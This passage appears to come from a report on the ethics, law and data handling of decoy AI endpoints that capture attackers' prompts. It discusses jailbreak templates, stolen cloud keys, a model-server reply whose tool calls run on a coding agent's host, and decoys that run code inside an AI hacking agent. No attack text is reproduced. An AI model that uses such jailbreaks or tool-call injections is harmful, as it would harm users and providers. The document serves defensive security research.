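A session that Zenity recorded is a less convincing example of a bystander. Someone Zenity calls a threat actor "accidentally routed" an active session of OpenAI's Codex through one of the firm's sensors. The session exposed a scanner for open LiteLLM servers and the scanner's results. This person did not consent to the recording, but they were doing what the permissive argument assumes visitors do.

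Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes what may be a separate case, in which a Codex user's client leaked a GitHub username and a project name. The team traced these to an anonymous account, which it thinks probably belonged to the operator, and did not publish the username. A similar search could help a researcher warn a bystander, but it requires identifying someone who did not agree to be studied, and it could lead to the wrong person if several people work on the same project.

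A less intrusive decoy would return an error and stop recording when it detected signs of a bystander, such as real file paths or a request for a model that the decoy never offered. This would protect customers, but a reseller would soon drop a server that returned errors, and the study would lose most of what made Permiso's log useful. A compromise is to keep the standing instructions and any repeated jailbreak template, which the service's operator probably wrote, and discard the customer's own messages. Researchers could still study the operator's tactics but not how individual customers changed them.

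### The harm of giving real answers

A decoy with canned replies can record a request for a drug recipe without providing one. If a live model provides the recipe, researchers have to justify the answer as well as the recording. The live model in Permiso's account produced sexual role-play, a small percentage of which involved the sexual exploitation of children.

One defence of decoys is that visitors would have got the same output elsewhere, since thousands of open servers are online and a single decoy adds little to the supply. This defence is weaker when the visitor wants a commercial model that requires a key. It also doesn't account for the people whom the output might harm. Sysdig, for example, watched an attack tool use an exposed model server for its reasoning. The owners of the websites the tool examined gained nothing from this observation unless somebody used it to protect them.

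Using a weakened model can increase the total harm. Suppose a strong model complies with 2 percent of harmful requests and a weakened one with 60 percent. The weakened model would give 30 times as many harmful answers, so total harm would fall only if each answer were, on average, less than a thirtieth as harmful. That is plausible for chemistry, where a small model gets many details wrong, but much less plausible for abusive fiction, which a small model can write fluently.

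A spending cap limits how much output a decoy supplies, and it may cost surprisingly little data. At just under 5 cents a call, a cap of $100 on Permiso's account would have paid for about 2,100 calls and run out in little more than an hour of heavy use. If each conversation took 25 calls, that would be about 85 conversations. A random sample of 85 has a good chance of including any template used in 3 percent of conversations:

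1 − 0.97⁸⁵ ≈ 0.92

However, the first hour is not a random sample and would miss templates the operator introduced later. A small daily cap would cover a longer period, but some thieves would abandon a key that kept running out.

Researchers can also run the real model privately, record whether the jailbreak worked, and send the visitor a harmless answer in place of a harmful one. This preserves the result of the first attempt but distorts everything after it. Visitors who receive a refusal may retry a jailbreak that had succeeded, while those who receive a convincing but useless answer may stop. False instructions can also be dangerous if somebody follows them. Visitors who want sexual role-play are unlikely to be satisfied with a harmless version for long.

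Some jailbreaks don't require a substitute answer. In one from Lenhard's log, for example, the sender asked only for a harmless phrase. A live model could provide a real answer, which would show whether the jailbreak worked, and the decoy could switch to substitute answers once the sender asked for something harmful.

Other content should end the session immediately, even if that means losing data. Amazon, not the researchers, stopped the calls to Permiso's account. A classifier that suspended the key at the first sexual content involving a child would have prevented most of that output. It would also have suspended the key for some false alarms, so someone would have to review its decisions quickly. Even with early suspension, the log would still contain the jailbreak templates if nearly every conversation used the same few.

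Stopping a session can even produce data. When Zenity Labs blocked the agent aimed at a French auction site, the agent's operator repeatedly sent retry commands, which suggested that a person was steering the attack. Zenity Labs withheld the site's name but does not report warning its owner. A stopping rule should specify who contacts the intended victim and how soon.

Live models create a further risk when the visitor is a coding agent. As Security Arsenal explains, the endpoint's reply can contain tool calls that the agent runs on the user's computer, sometimes without the user's approval. Even an ordinary, helpful reply from a decoy model could therefore change a bystander's files. The SANS decoy triggered no tools. Researchers can remove tool calls from every reply, but the agent will probably stall after one step, which would teach them little about how it works.

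Some decoys deliberately run code on the machine that connects to them. David (2026), in *ARTEX Honeypots*, describes seven built by the security firm NebuSec to exploit ARTEX, an AI hacking agent. In laboratory tests, six of them ran NebuSec's code inside the agent's container in 33 of 36 runs, and the seventh succeeded in all 8. The argument for passive decoys does not cover this method. If a criminal were running the agent on a hacked machine, the code would run on a victim's computer.

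### Entrapment and planted keys

In the United States, entrapment is a legal defence only if government agents induced a crime that the defendant was not already disposed to commit, rather than just providing an opportunity. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had ordered illegal material only after government agents had spent more than two years sending him mail designed to interest him in it.

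English courts can halt a prosecution because of entrapment, although it is not a defence. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords asked whether the police had done more than present the defendant with an unexceptional opportunity to commit a crime. In the United States, a defendant could not normally claim entrapment by an independent researcher's decoy, because the researcher is not a government agent. That could change if the police directed the study.

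The moral complaint is that researchers should not cause people to do wrong and then study them for it. This complaint applies no matter who runs the decoy. The test is whether the person would probably have done much the same without the bait.

By this test, the thief hrbrmstr recorded has little basis for complaint, because their script was looking for credentials before the thief could have known that the decoy contained any.

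Planting a key is a more active step than leaving a port open, but the person who uses the key has less excuse. Some people who use an open model server with no password may believe that the owner doesn't mind, but that is much harder to believe about a private key to someone else's cloud account.

Where researchers plant the key also affects how close they come to inducement. Permiso left its key in a file on GitHub, so people who used it had to recognise a key and decide to try it. Posting the same key on a forum as free access would come much closer to inducement, and it would attract people who had never looked for stolen keys. The Raspberry Pi decoy falls somewhere between the two, because its owner advertised the open server's model as having no safety training.

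Hammouchi and Lenzini plan to plant keys where thieves already collect them. That seems defensible, but InferD's design can no longer guarantee that nobody is entrapped, because entrapment will depend on where the team puts the keys and what it writes beside them. Planting a working key also burdens the company that issued it. Permiso's key led Amazon to open three support cases, so researchers should get the provider's agreement first. The provider might then exempt the account from its usual protections, which would let the study run longer but make the researchers responsible for stopping abuse.

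Decoys that encourage visitors to go further are the most open to the complaint of entrapment. The bait questions in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, for example, might lead a curious user to make a request they would never have made alone. Wu and colleagues tested the questions only on simulated attackers, so nobody knows how often this would happen. Researchers could find out by giving bait questions to a random half of the users flagged as suspicious and comparing what the two groups request next. If the group with bait asked for worse things, the questions would be creating some of the behaviour the study was supposed to measure. An ethics board should ask for a small trial with volunteers first.

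### Customers who are never told

A company that diverts requests deceives its own users, who chose its product, may have paid for it, and did not go looking for an exposed server. Jin writes in the ethics statement for HoneyRoute that "no user-visible behavior of benign clients is modified". Jin's own results contradict this, because the system diverted some harmless requests and put fake credentials in some of the replies.

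Most customers diverted to HoneyRoute's replica might notice nothing, but all their diverted requests would enter a log meant for attackers. If the system diverts 7 percent of harmless requests, as in the stress test, and the replica's answers to 7 percent of those differ materially from the production model's, about 0.5 percent of all harmless requests would receive a different answer (0.07 × 0.07).

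A decoy that misleads on purpose would do more damage. A network administrator who asks how to secure a firewall might follow a plausible but useless answer and leave the firewall open. Someone who tries a fake credential from the decoy's reply could set off an alert that marks them as a thief.

The system may also keep treating a misjudged customer as an attacker. Jin says the attacker profiles use only behaviour visible at the interface, such as timing and request structure, not authenticated user data. But the design also links sessions by a hash of the customer's key and by writing style, and records what each person seems to want. A key normally belongs to an account, so a company could connect the profile to a named customer.

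Jin relied on the standard logging consent of the company whose traffic the experiments used. Such consent may cover a recorded test set, but it does not clearly cover secretly replacing the product with a decoy. A company could add a general notice that it sends some suspicious requests to a research system. The notice would not tell users when this was happening, and it might reduce the data collected by less than expected. The AI attackers in *Honeyval* had such a warning and still usually failed to identify the model-backed decoys. Human users might react differently, and some would avoid the service.

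Unlike the owner of an open decoy, a company can usually contact the people it has deceived. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to explain any deception no later than the end of data collection and to let participants withdraw their data. A company could do the same for customers whom reviewers judge harmless. Withdrawals would remove some conversations from the results, but those conversations are mostly noise in a study of jailbreaks. Telling confirmed attackers would do more harm, because it would help them work out how they were detected.

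Secrecy also carries a commercial risk. The reaction to Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5 suggests that many customers would object to secret diversion.

### What ethics boards have reviewed

None of the decoy studies discussed here reports that an ethics board approved it or waived the need for consent. Elzer and colleagues obtained their university's permission to host decoys on its network, which is not an ethics review. They state that they followed widely accepted practices for honeypots and obscured source addresses before releasing their data. Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that InferD meets the relevant ethical standards but do not mention an ethics board. Jin is an independent researcher and may not have had access to one.

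Permiso, Zenity Labs and Lenhard published their work through security firms and do not discuss consent. US human-subjects rules mainly apply to federally funded research, so a firm that pays for its own decoys can usually proceed without review, and the studies with the most sensitive conversations therefore get the least outside scrutiny.

Asking an ethics board for a review does not guarantee one either. *Encore* (2015), a study of web censorship by Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster, made ordinary web users' browsers request pages that might be blocked in their countries, without asking the users. The ethics boards at Georgia Tech and Princeton declined to review the project formally because they did not consider it human-subjects research. The conference that accepted the paper still attached a statement about the ethical concerns.

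A board could reasonably reach the same conclusion about a decoy that records scanners asking for a list of models, but that conclusion would be harder to defend for a decoy that holds conversations with people. Researchers should therefore describe in their application the people they may record by accident as well as the attackers they hope to attract. They should include a realistic example, such as a reseller sending a thousand customers to the decoy overnight, and name someone with the authority to shut the decoy down that night.

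## Storing, sharing and publishing captured prompts

Operators of a decoy endpoint have to decide how long to keep the prompts it records and who else may read them. These logs can need much more protection than those of conventional honeypots, which collect mostly commands and malware, because people tell language models about their work and private lives.

| What the log may contain | Example | Who could suffer from a leak |
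|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | Every decoy records them | Visitors, and anyone who later gets the same address |
| Intimate conversations | The role-play in Permiso's log | The service's customers |
| Source code and file listings | The coding session that reached the SANS decoy | The developer and their employer |
| Keys that may still work | The 40 keys one visitor tried on Zenity Labs' decoys | The keys' owners |
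| Other people's details | The Brazilian website that Permiso's intruder often gave as its company's | Whoever runs the website |
| Sexual text involving minors | A small percentage of Permiso's log | Any real child it describes |

Captured prompts can also include images. Hammouchi and Lenzini found three in chat messages to one of InferD's imitation services and judged them benign because the files were valid and had nothing appended. That check can rule out appended code, but it doesn't examine what the pictures show.

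### Data-protection law in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator who has legal means of identifying the visitor through the internet provider's records. Sokol, Míšek and Husák (2017), in *Honeypots and honeynets*, point out that being able to give the address to the police might count as such means. Honeypot operators also can't easily tell which addresses belong to people rather than unattended machines. Sokol and his colleagues therefore advise treating every address as personal data.

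Researchers do not necessarily need consent to process personal data in captured prompts. Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest, unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh it, and recital 49 recognises network security as such an interest. Public authorities cannot use this ground for their official tasks, so a public university may have to rely instead on the ground for work in the public interest.

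Sokol and colleagues conclude that research honeypots can rely on legitimate interest. They wrote before the GDPR took effect, but the directive it replaced had a very similar provision. They reason that the possible harm is low because an IP address reveals little by itself. That reasoning is hard to apply to captured prompts such as two days of other people's sexual role-play, which reveal a great deal.

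Article 9 also prohibits processing data about a person's sex life unless a specific exception applies, such as one for research under EU or national law. According to GRC Report's *EDPB Draws Sharper Lines Around Anonymous Data & AI Web Scraping*, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, sees no general exemption for sensitive data that a web scraper collects by accident, and a decoy's operator should not expect more lenient treatment for sensitive data in captured prompts.

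*Privacy and Legal Implications Regarding the Processing of Honeypot Data* (Ngoma, Mpekoa and Pieterse, 2026) examines honeypots under both the GDPR and South Africa's POPI Act. Unlike the GDPR, the POPI Act can protect information about companies as well as people, so it may apply to a captured coding session that names an employer.

A more recent ruling affects what researchers can share. An EU agency had sent comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that such pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may be unable to identify who wrote the comments. But the agency's duty to tell people about the transfer depended on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

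The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 follow the same approach. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same dataset can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. If a decoy team gives masked prompts to a university that cannot identify the senders, the prompts might therefore be anonymous for the university but still personal data for the team. Public release is much harder to justify on this basis because anyone may download the data, including someone who has the information needed to identify the senders.

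These rules may change. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) reports that member states want a planned reform to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, but they had not yet negotiated the final text in October 2026.

### Recording conversations in the United States

The federal Wiretap Act (18 U.S.C. § 2511) generally prohibits intercepting the contents of electronic communications. However, a private party to a communication may record it, unless they do so to commit a crime or a civil wrong. An ordinary decoy receives the visitor's request and answers it, so its operator has a good claim to be a party.

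The claim is weaker for a proxy that saves each prompt and forwards it to a commercial model, because the sender may be trying to communicate with the model's provider. Another exception covers the communications of computer trespassers, but only investigators acting under government authority can use it. Some states are stricter. California, for example, requires all parties to consent before anyone records a confidential communication.

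Sokol and colleagues raise a related concern about honeypots inside chat services. They warn that a researcher looking for suspicious messages will sometimes read an innocent person's, and they compare this to wiretapping without a court order. The comparison fits a service that carries messages between people better than a chatbot, whose provider is the intended recipient. But it would fit a chatbot more closely if the provider diverted conversations to outside researchers.

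### Sexual material involving minors

US law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse imagery to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it, and to preserve the reported material for a year. It does not require them to search for such imagery. It is unclear whether a researcher running a decoy counts as a provider, so the team should ask a lawyer before launch.

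The federal definition of child pornography covers only visual material, so fictional text like that in Permiso's log would not normally trigger this duty. But providers must also report apparent attempts to entice or traffic a child, which a text conversation could reveal. Distributing obscene text can also be a federal crime, and Canada's definition of child sexual abuse material includes some written works. Sending a log to a colleague in another country may therefore be illegal even if it is lawful to hold the log at home.

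Images of child sexual abuse are more urgent, because possessing them is a crime. Federal law offers a defence to someone who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to a law enforcement agency, without letting anyone else see them. A researcher who forwards one to a colleague for a second opinion could lose that defence. A decoy that doesn't need images should discard all of them before saving the request.

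### Collecting less and masking addresses

A decoy cannot leak data it never stores, but discarding too much can ruin a study. Hammouchi and Lenzini could analyse the key-stealing script only because InferD had saved complete requests, including content that matched no known attack.

Removing repeated history is a safer saving. If a user writes 25 messages and the chat program resends the history with each one, the log holds

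1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325

copies of the user's messages. Keeping only the last request from each branch of the conversation leaves far less text to check for names.

The next step is to separate the prompts from the addresses that sent them. A common method is to replace each address with its hash, but a plain hash offers almost no protection. The older and still common form of internet address, IPv4, allows 2³² combinations, or about 4.3 billion. A computer that makes a billion guesses a second, which a single graphics card can do, will hash them all in

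2³² / 10⁹ ≈ 4.3 seconds

and can then look up every address in the dataset. A salt (extra text mixed in before hashing) doesn't help if the team publishes it with the data. Even with a different public salt for each of Ollure's 2,793 addresses, reversing them all would take at most 3.3 hours.

A long secret key solves this problem, because an attacker would have to guess the key too. At the same speed, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10²² years. *Measurement of eDonkey Activity with Distributed Honeypots* (2009), a study of a file-sharing network, describes another solution. Each honeypot hashed addresses before writing anything to disk. A central computer later replaced the first hash with 0, the second with 1, and so on, using the same number for an address across all honeypots. Researchers could still follow a visitor, but nobody could work out an address from its number alone.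 Either method works only if the team protects or destroys the key or lookup table.

Addresses can also appear inside a request. A forwarding header may repeat the sender's IP address, and three model names in Ollure's log contained the IP address of an outside server. Elzer and colleagues blanked out that address in their paper, and anyone publishing a dataset needs to blank out such addresses too.

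### Identification from the remaining text

In 2006, AOL published about 20 million web searches after replacing its users' names with numbers. *New York Times* reporters identified one woman from her searches for local services and for people with her surname. Prompts tend to be longer than searches and can contain more personal detail. Giving each sender a permanent number makes identification easier, because one revealing message then exposes everything else that person wrote. Using a new number for each conversation limits this exposure, but other researchers can no longer count senders reliably.

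The file-sharing study replaced every word in its file names that appeared less often than a set threshold, because people's names are usually rare. This method could miss names in a prompt log. If a customer gives their name in the first of 25 messages, it may appear 25 times because the program resends it with each later message, so it would survive a threshold of 10. Counting the conversations that contain each word would avoid this, but the filter would still delete the odd spellings and encodings that some jailbreaks rely on.

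Timing can identify a sender without any personal text. InferD and Ollure both ran in July 2026, so anyone with an unmasked log from one could look for visitors that sent similar requests to both at nearly the same times. William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* lists the absence of such links as one of the draft guidelines' criteria. If a record can very probably be linked to the same individual in another dataset, the holder has to check whether the link allows identification in practice. A team can reduce the risk by publishing the delays between requests in a session instead of their exact times.

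Published prompts can expose the decoy as well as its visitors. Ollure's log has 31 different model names with outside web addresses, most of which contain random strings. It also has 1,531 distinct requests to reverse a token. If a scanner's operator recorded which string went to which server, they could search the public dataset for those strings and learn which servers were decoys. Replacing random strings with new ones of the same length and type prevents this and preserves the form of the prompt. Otherwise, the team should move the decoys to new addresses before publishing.

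### Scanning, access and deletion

A scan for secrets can search for the known formats of keys, as the thief's script on InferD did. But secrets and harmful content may be encoded. Hammouchi and Lenzini tried to decode every sufficiently long stretch of text from base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters. They then tried four kinds of decompression and repeated the process to catch text encoded twice. This process could still miss other encodings.

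Researchers should not test whether a captured key works, because that could mean accessing someone's account without permission. They can report the key to the company that issued it and keep only a keyed hash of it, which is enough to recognise the same key later. Because the keys are untested, some of those reported will be fake, such as the payment key that Lenhard's visitor invented.

Few people need the raw log, since most analysts can work with masked prompts while one person controls the lookup table. Sorting prompts with a commercial model also sends them to that model's provider, so a model on the team's own hardware is better for private conversations. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* lists secure processing environments and confidentiality arrangements among the EDPB's recommended safeguards.

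There is no standard deletion date. *A Survey on Honeypot Software and Data Analysis* (2016) reports that Germany at the time allowed full addresses to be stored for up to seven days to keep services running. Sokol and colleagues suggest deleting data after about a month if the honeypot protects an organisation's own network, and accept a longer period for research. *Gotta catch 'em all* (2021), a study of how to detect honeypots, reports anonymising addresses three months after the research ended.

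It makes sense to set different deletion dates for different data. Once the analysts have reconstructed sessions and removed known scanners, they have little use for full addresses. A team studying leaked keys can also delete addresses early if it puts a different key in each hiding place, because the key then links the theft to the later use, even though thieves may test a key weeks before using it. The schedule should cover backups and copies on analysts' computers, and make an exception for material that the law requires the team to preserve.

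### How decoy teams have shared their data

| Team | What they share | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| Elzer and colleagues | All of Ollure's captured requests, with source addresses masked | Anyone |
| Lenhard | The full dataset | People who ask by email |
| Permiso | Complete prompt and activity logs from the busy period | Anthropic and Amazon |
| Permiso | 53 addresses linked to thefts of model access, and common jailbreak templates | Anyone |
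| Hammouchi and Lenzini | InferD's code and data formats, but not the captured requests | Anyone |

Elzer and colleagues took the most open approach, which was probably reasonable for this log. It consists mostly of test questions, contains no harmful answers and is short enough for a person to check once duplicates are removed. But they don't explain in the paper how they masked the addresses, so readers can't judge whether the masking would withstand the attack on plain hashes.

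Vasilomanolakis, one of Ollure's designers, had earlier helped to release honeypot data under much stricter conditions. *A dataset of hybrid IoT/OT honeypots* (Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis, 2022) offers its data only to academic researchers who sign a legal agreement, because the data include network addresses. Masking addresses may be enough to make logs of conventional attacks publishable, but it does not hide the conversations in a log like Permiso's, which are more sensitive than the addresses.

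Lenhard's offer lets the team ask who wants the data and why, but he publishes no conditions for access. Without a written agreement, a recipient could pass on the whole dataset.

The recipients of Permiso's evidence had good reasons to see it, but they may also have been unusually able to identify people in it. If one of the role-play customers had pasted the same story into an ordinary Claude account, Anthropic might have been able to match the two copies. Sending only the jailbreak templates would have reduced this risk.

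Permiso's published list of IP addresses helps companies find the same thieves in their own records, but one of the networks it names belongs to a Philippine telephone company. Such providers often reassign addresses, so a company that blocks one indefinitely may end up blocking someone else. A published list should include the dates each address was active and a date to stop using it.

### Whether to publish the text of jailbreaks

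Other researchers need the captured prompts to check a study's results, including what it counted as a jailbreak. People who build jailbreak detectors also need recent examples to train them.

The main objection to publishing captured prompts is that attackers can copy them. How much this helps attackers depends on whether the text is already public, whether it still works and what it gets a model to do. Permiso had found the common templates in open communities, so collecting them on VirusTotal gave attackers little they could not already get. A new jailbreak also adds little when attackers can abliterate the model instead. The case for withholding text is strongest when a jailbreak is new and works on a commercial model with strong safeguards.

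In that case, the model's developer should hear about it first. Amazon told Permiso that the jailbreaks were not specific to its hosting service, so fixing them was mainly Anthropic's job. Permiso had also seen evidence of similar thefts affecting models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, but it names only Anthropic and Amazon as recipients of its logs. A template written for one model may work on others, so a team should test it on several with a harmless request and notify each developer whose safeguards fail.

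Delaying publication gives developers time to respond. Permiso published at least 47 days after first contacting Anthropic, while Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally allows 90 days for a fix. A jailbreak is harder to fix than most software flaws because blocking one wording may not block the tactic behind it. Before releasing a captured prompt, the team should test the original and several rewordings on the current model. If these prompts still work when the deadline arrives, the team can publish a description of the tactic and withhold the prompts.

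Publishing only tactic labels is safer, but readers have to trust the coders. An outside researcher could label a sample under a confidentiality agreement, and the team could publish how closely the two sets of labels match. Hashes can help others find the same material without seeing it. Hammouchi and Lenzini published the size of each key-stealing script and the first eight characters of its hash, so other teams can search their own logs for exact copies. An unrelated file has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching a given prefix, but this method would miss edited copies of a jailbreak.

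Vetted access lets others study the text itself. Access should depend on the recipient's purpose, security and deletion plans. A rule that admits only university staff, like the one for the 2022 dataset, would exclude independent researchers and the security firms that run many of the decoys. The team could also trace leaks by planting a different bait credential in each recipient's copy, much as Moore's team did with AI providers.
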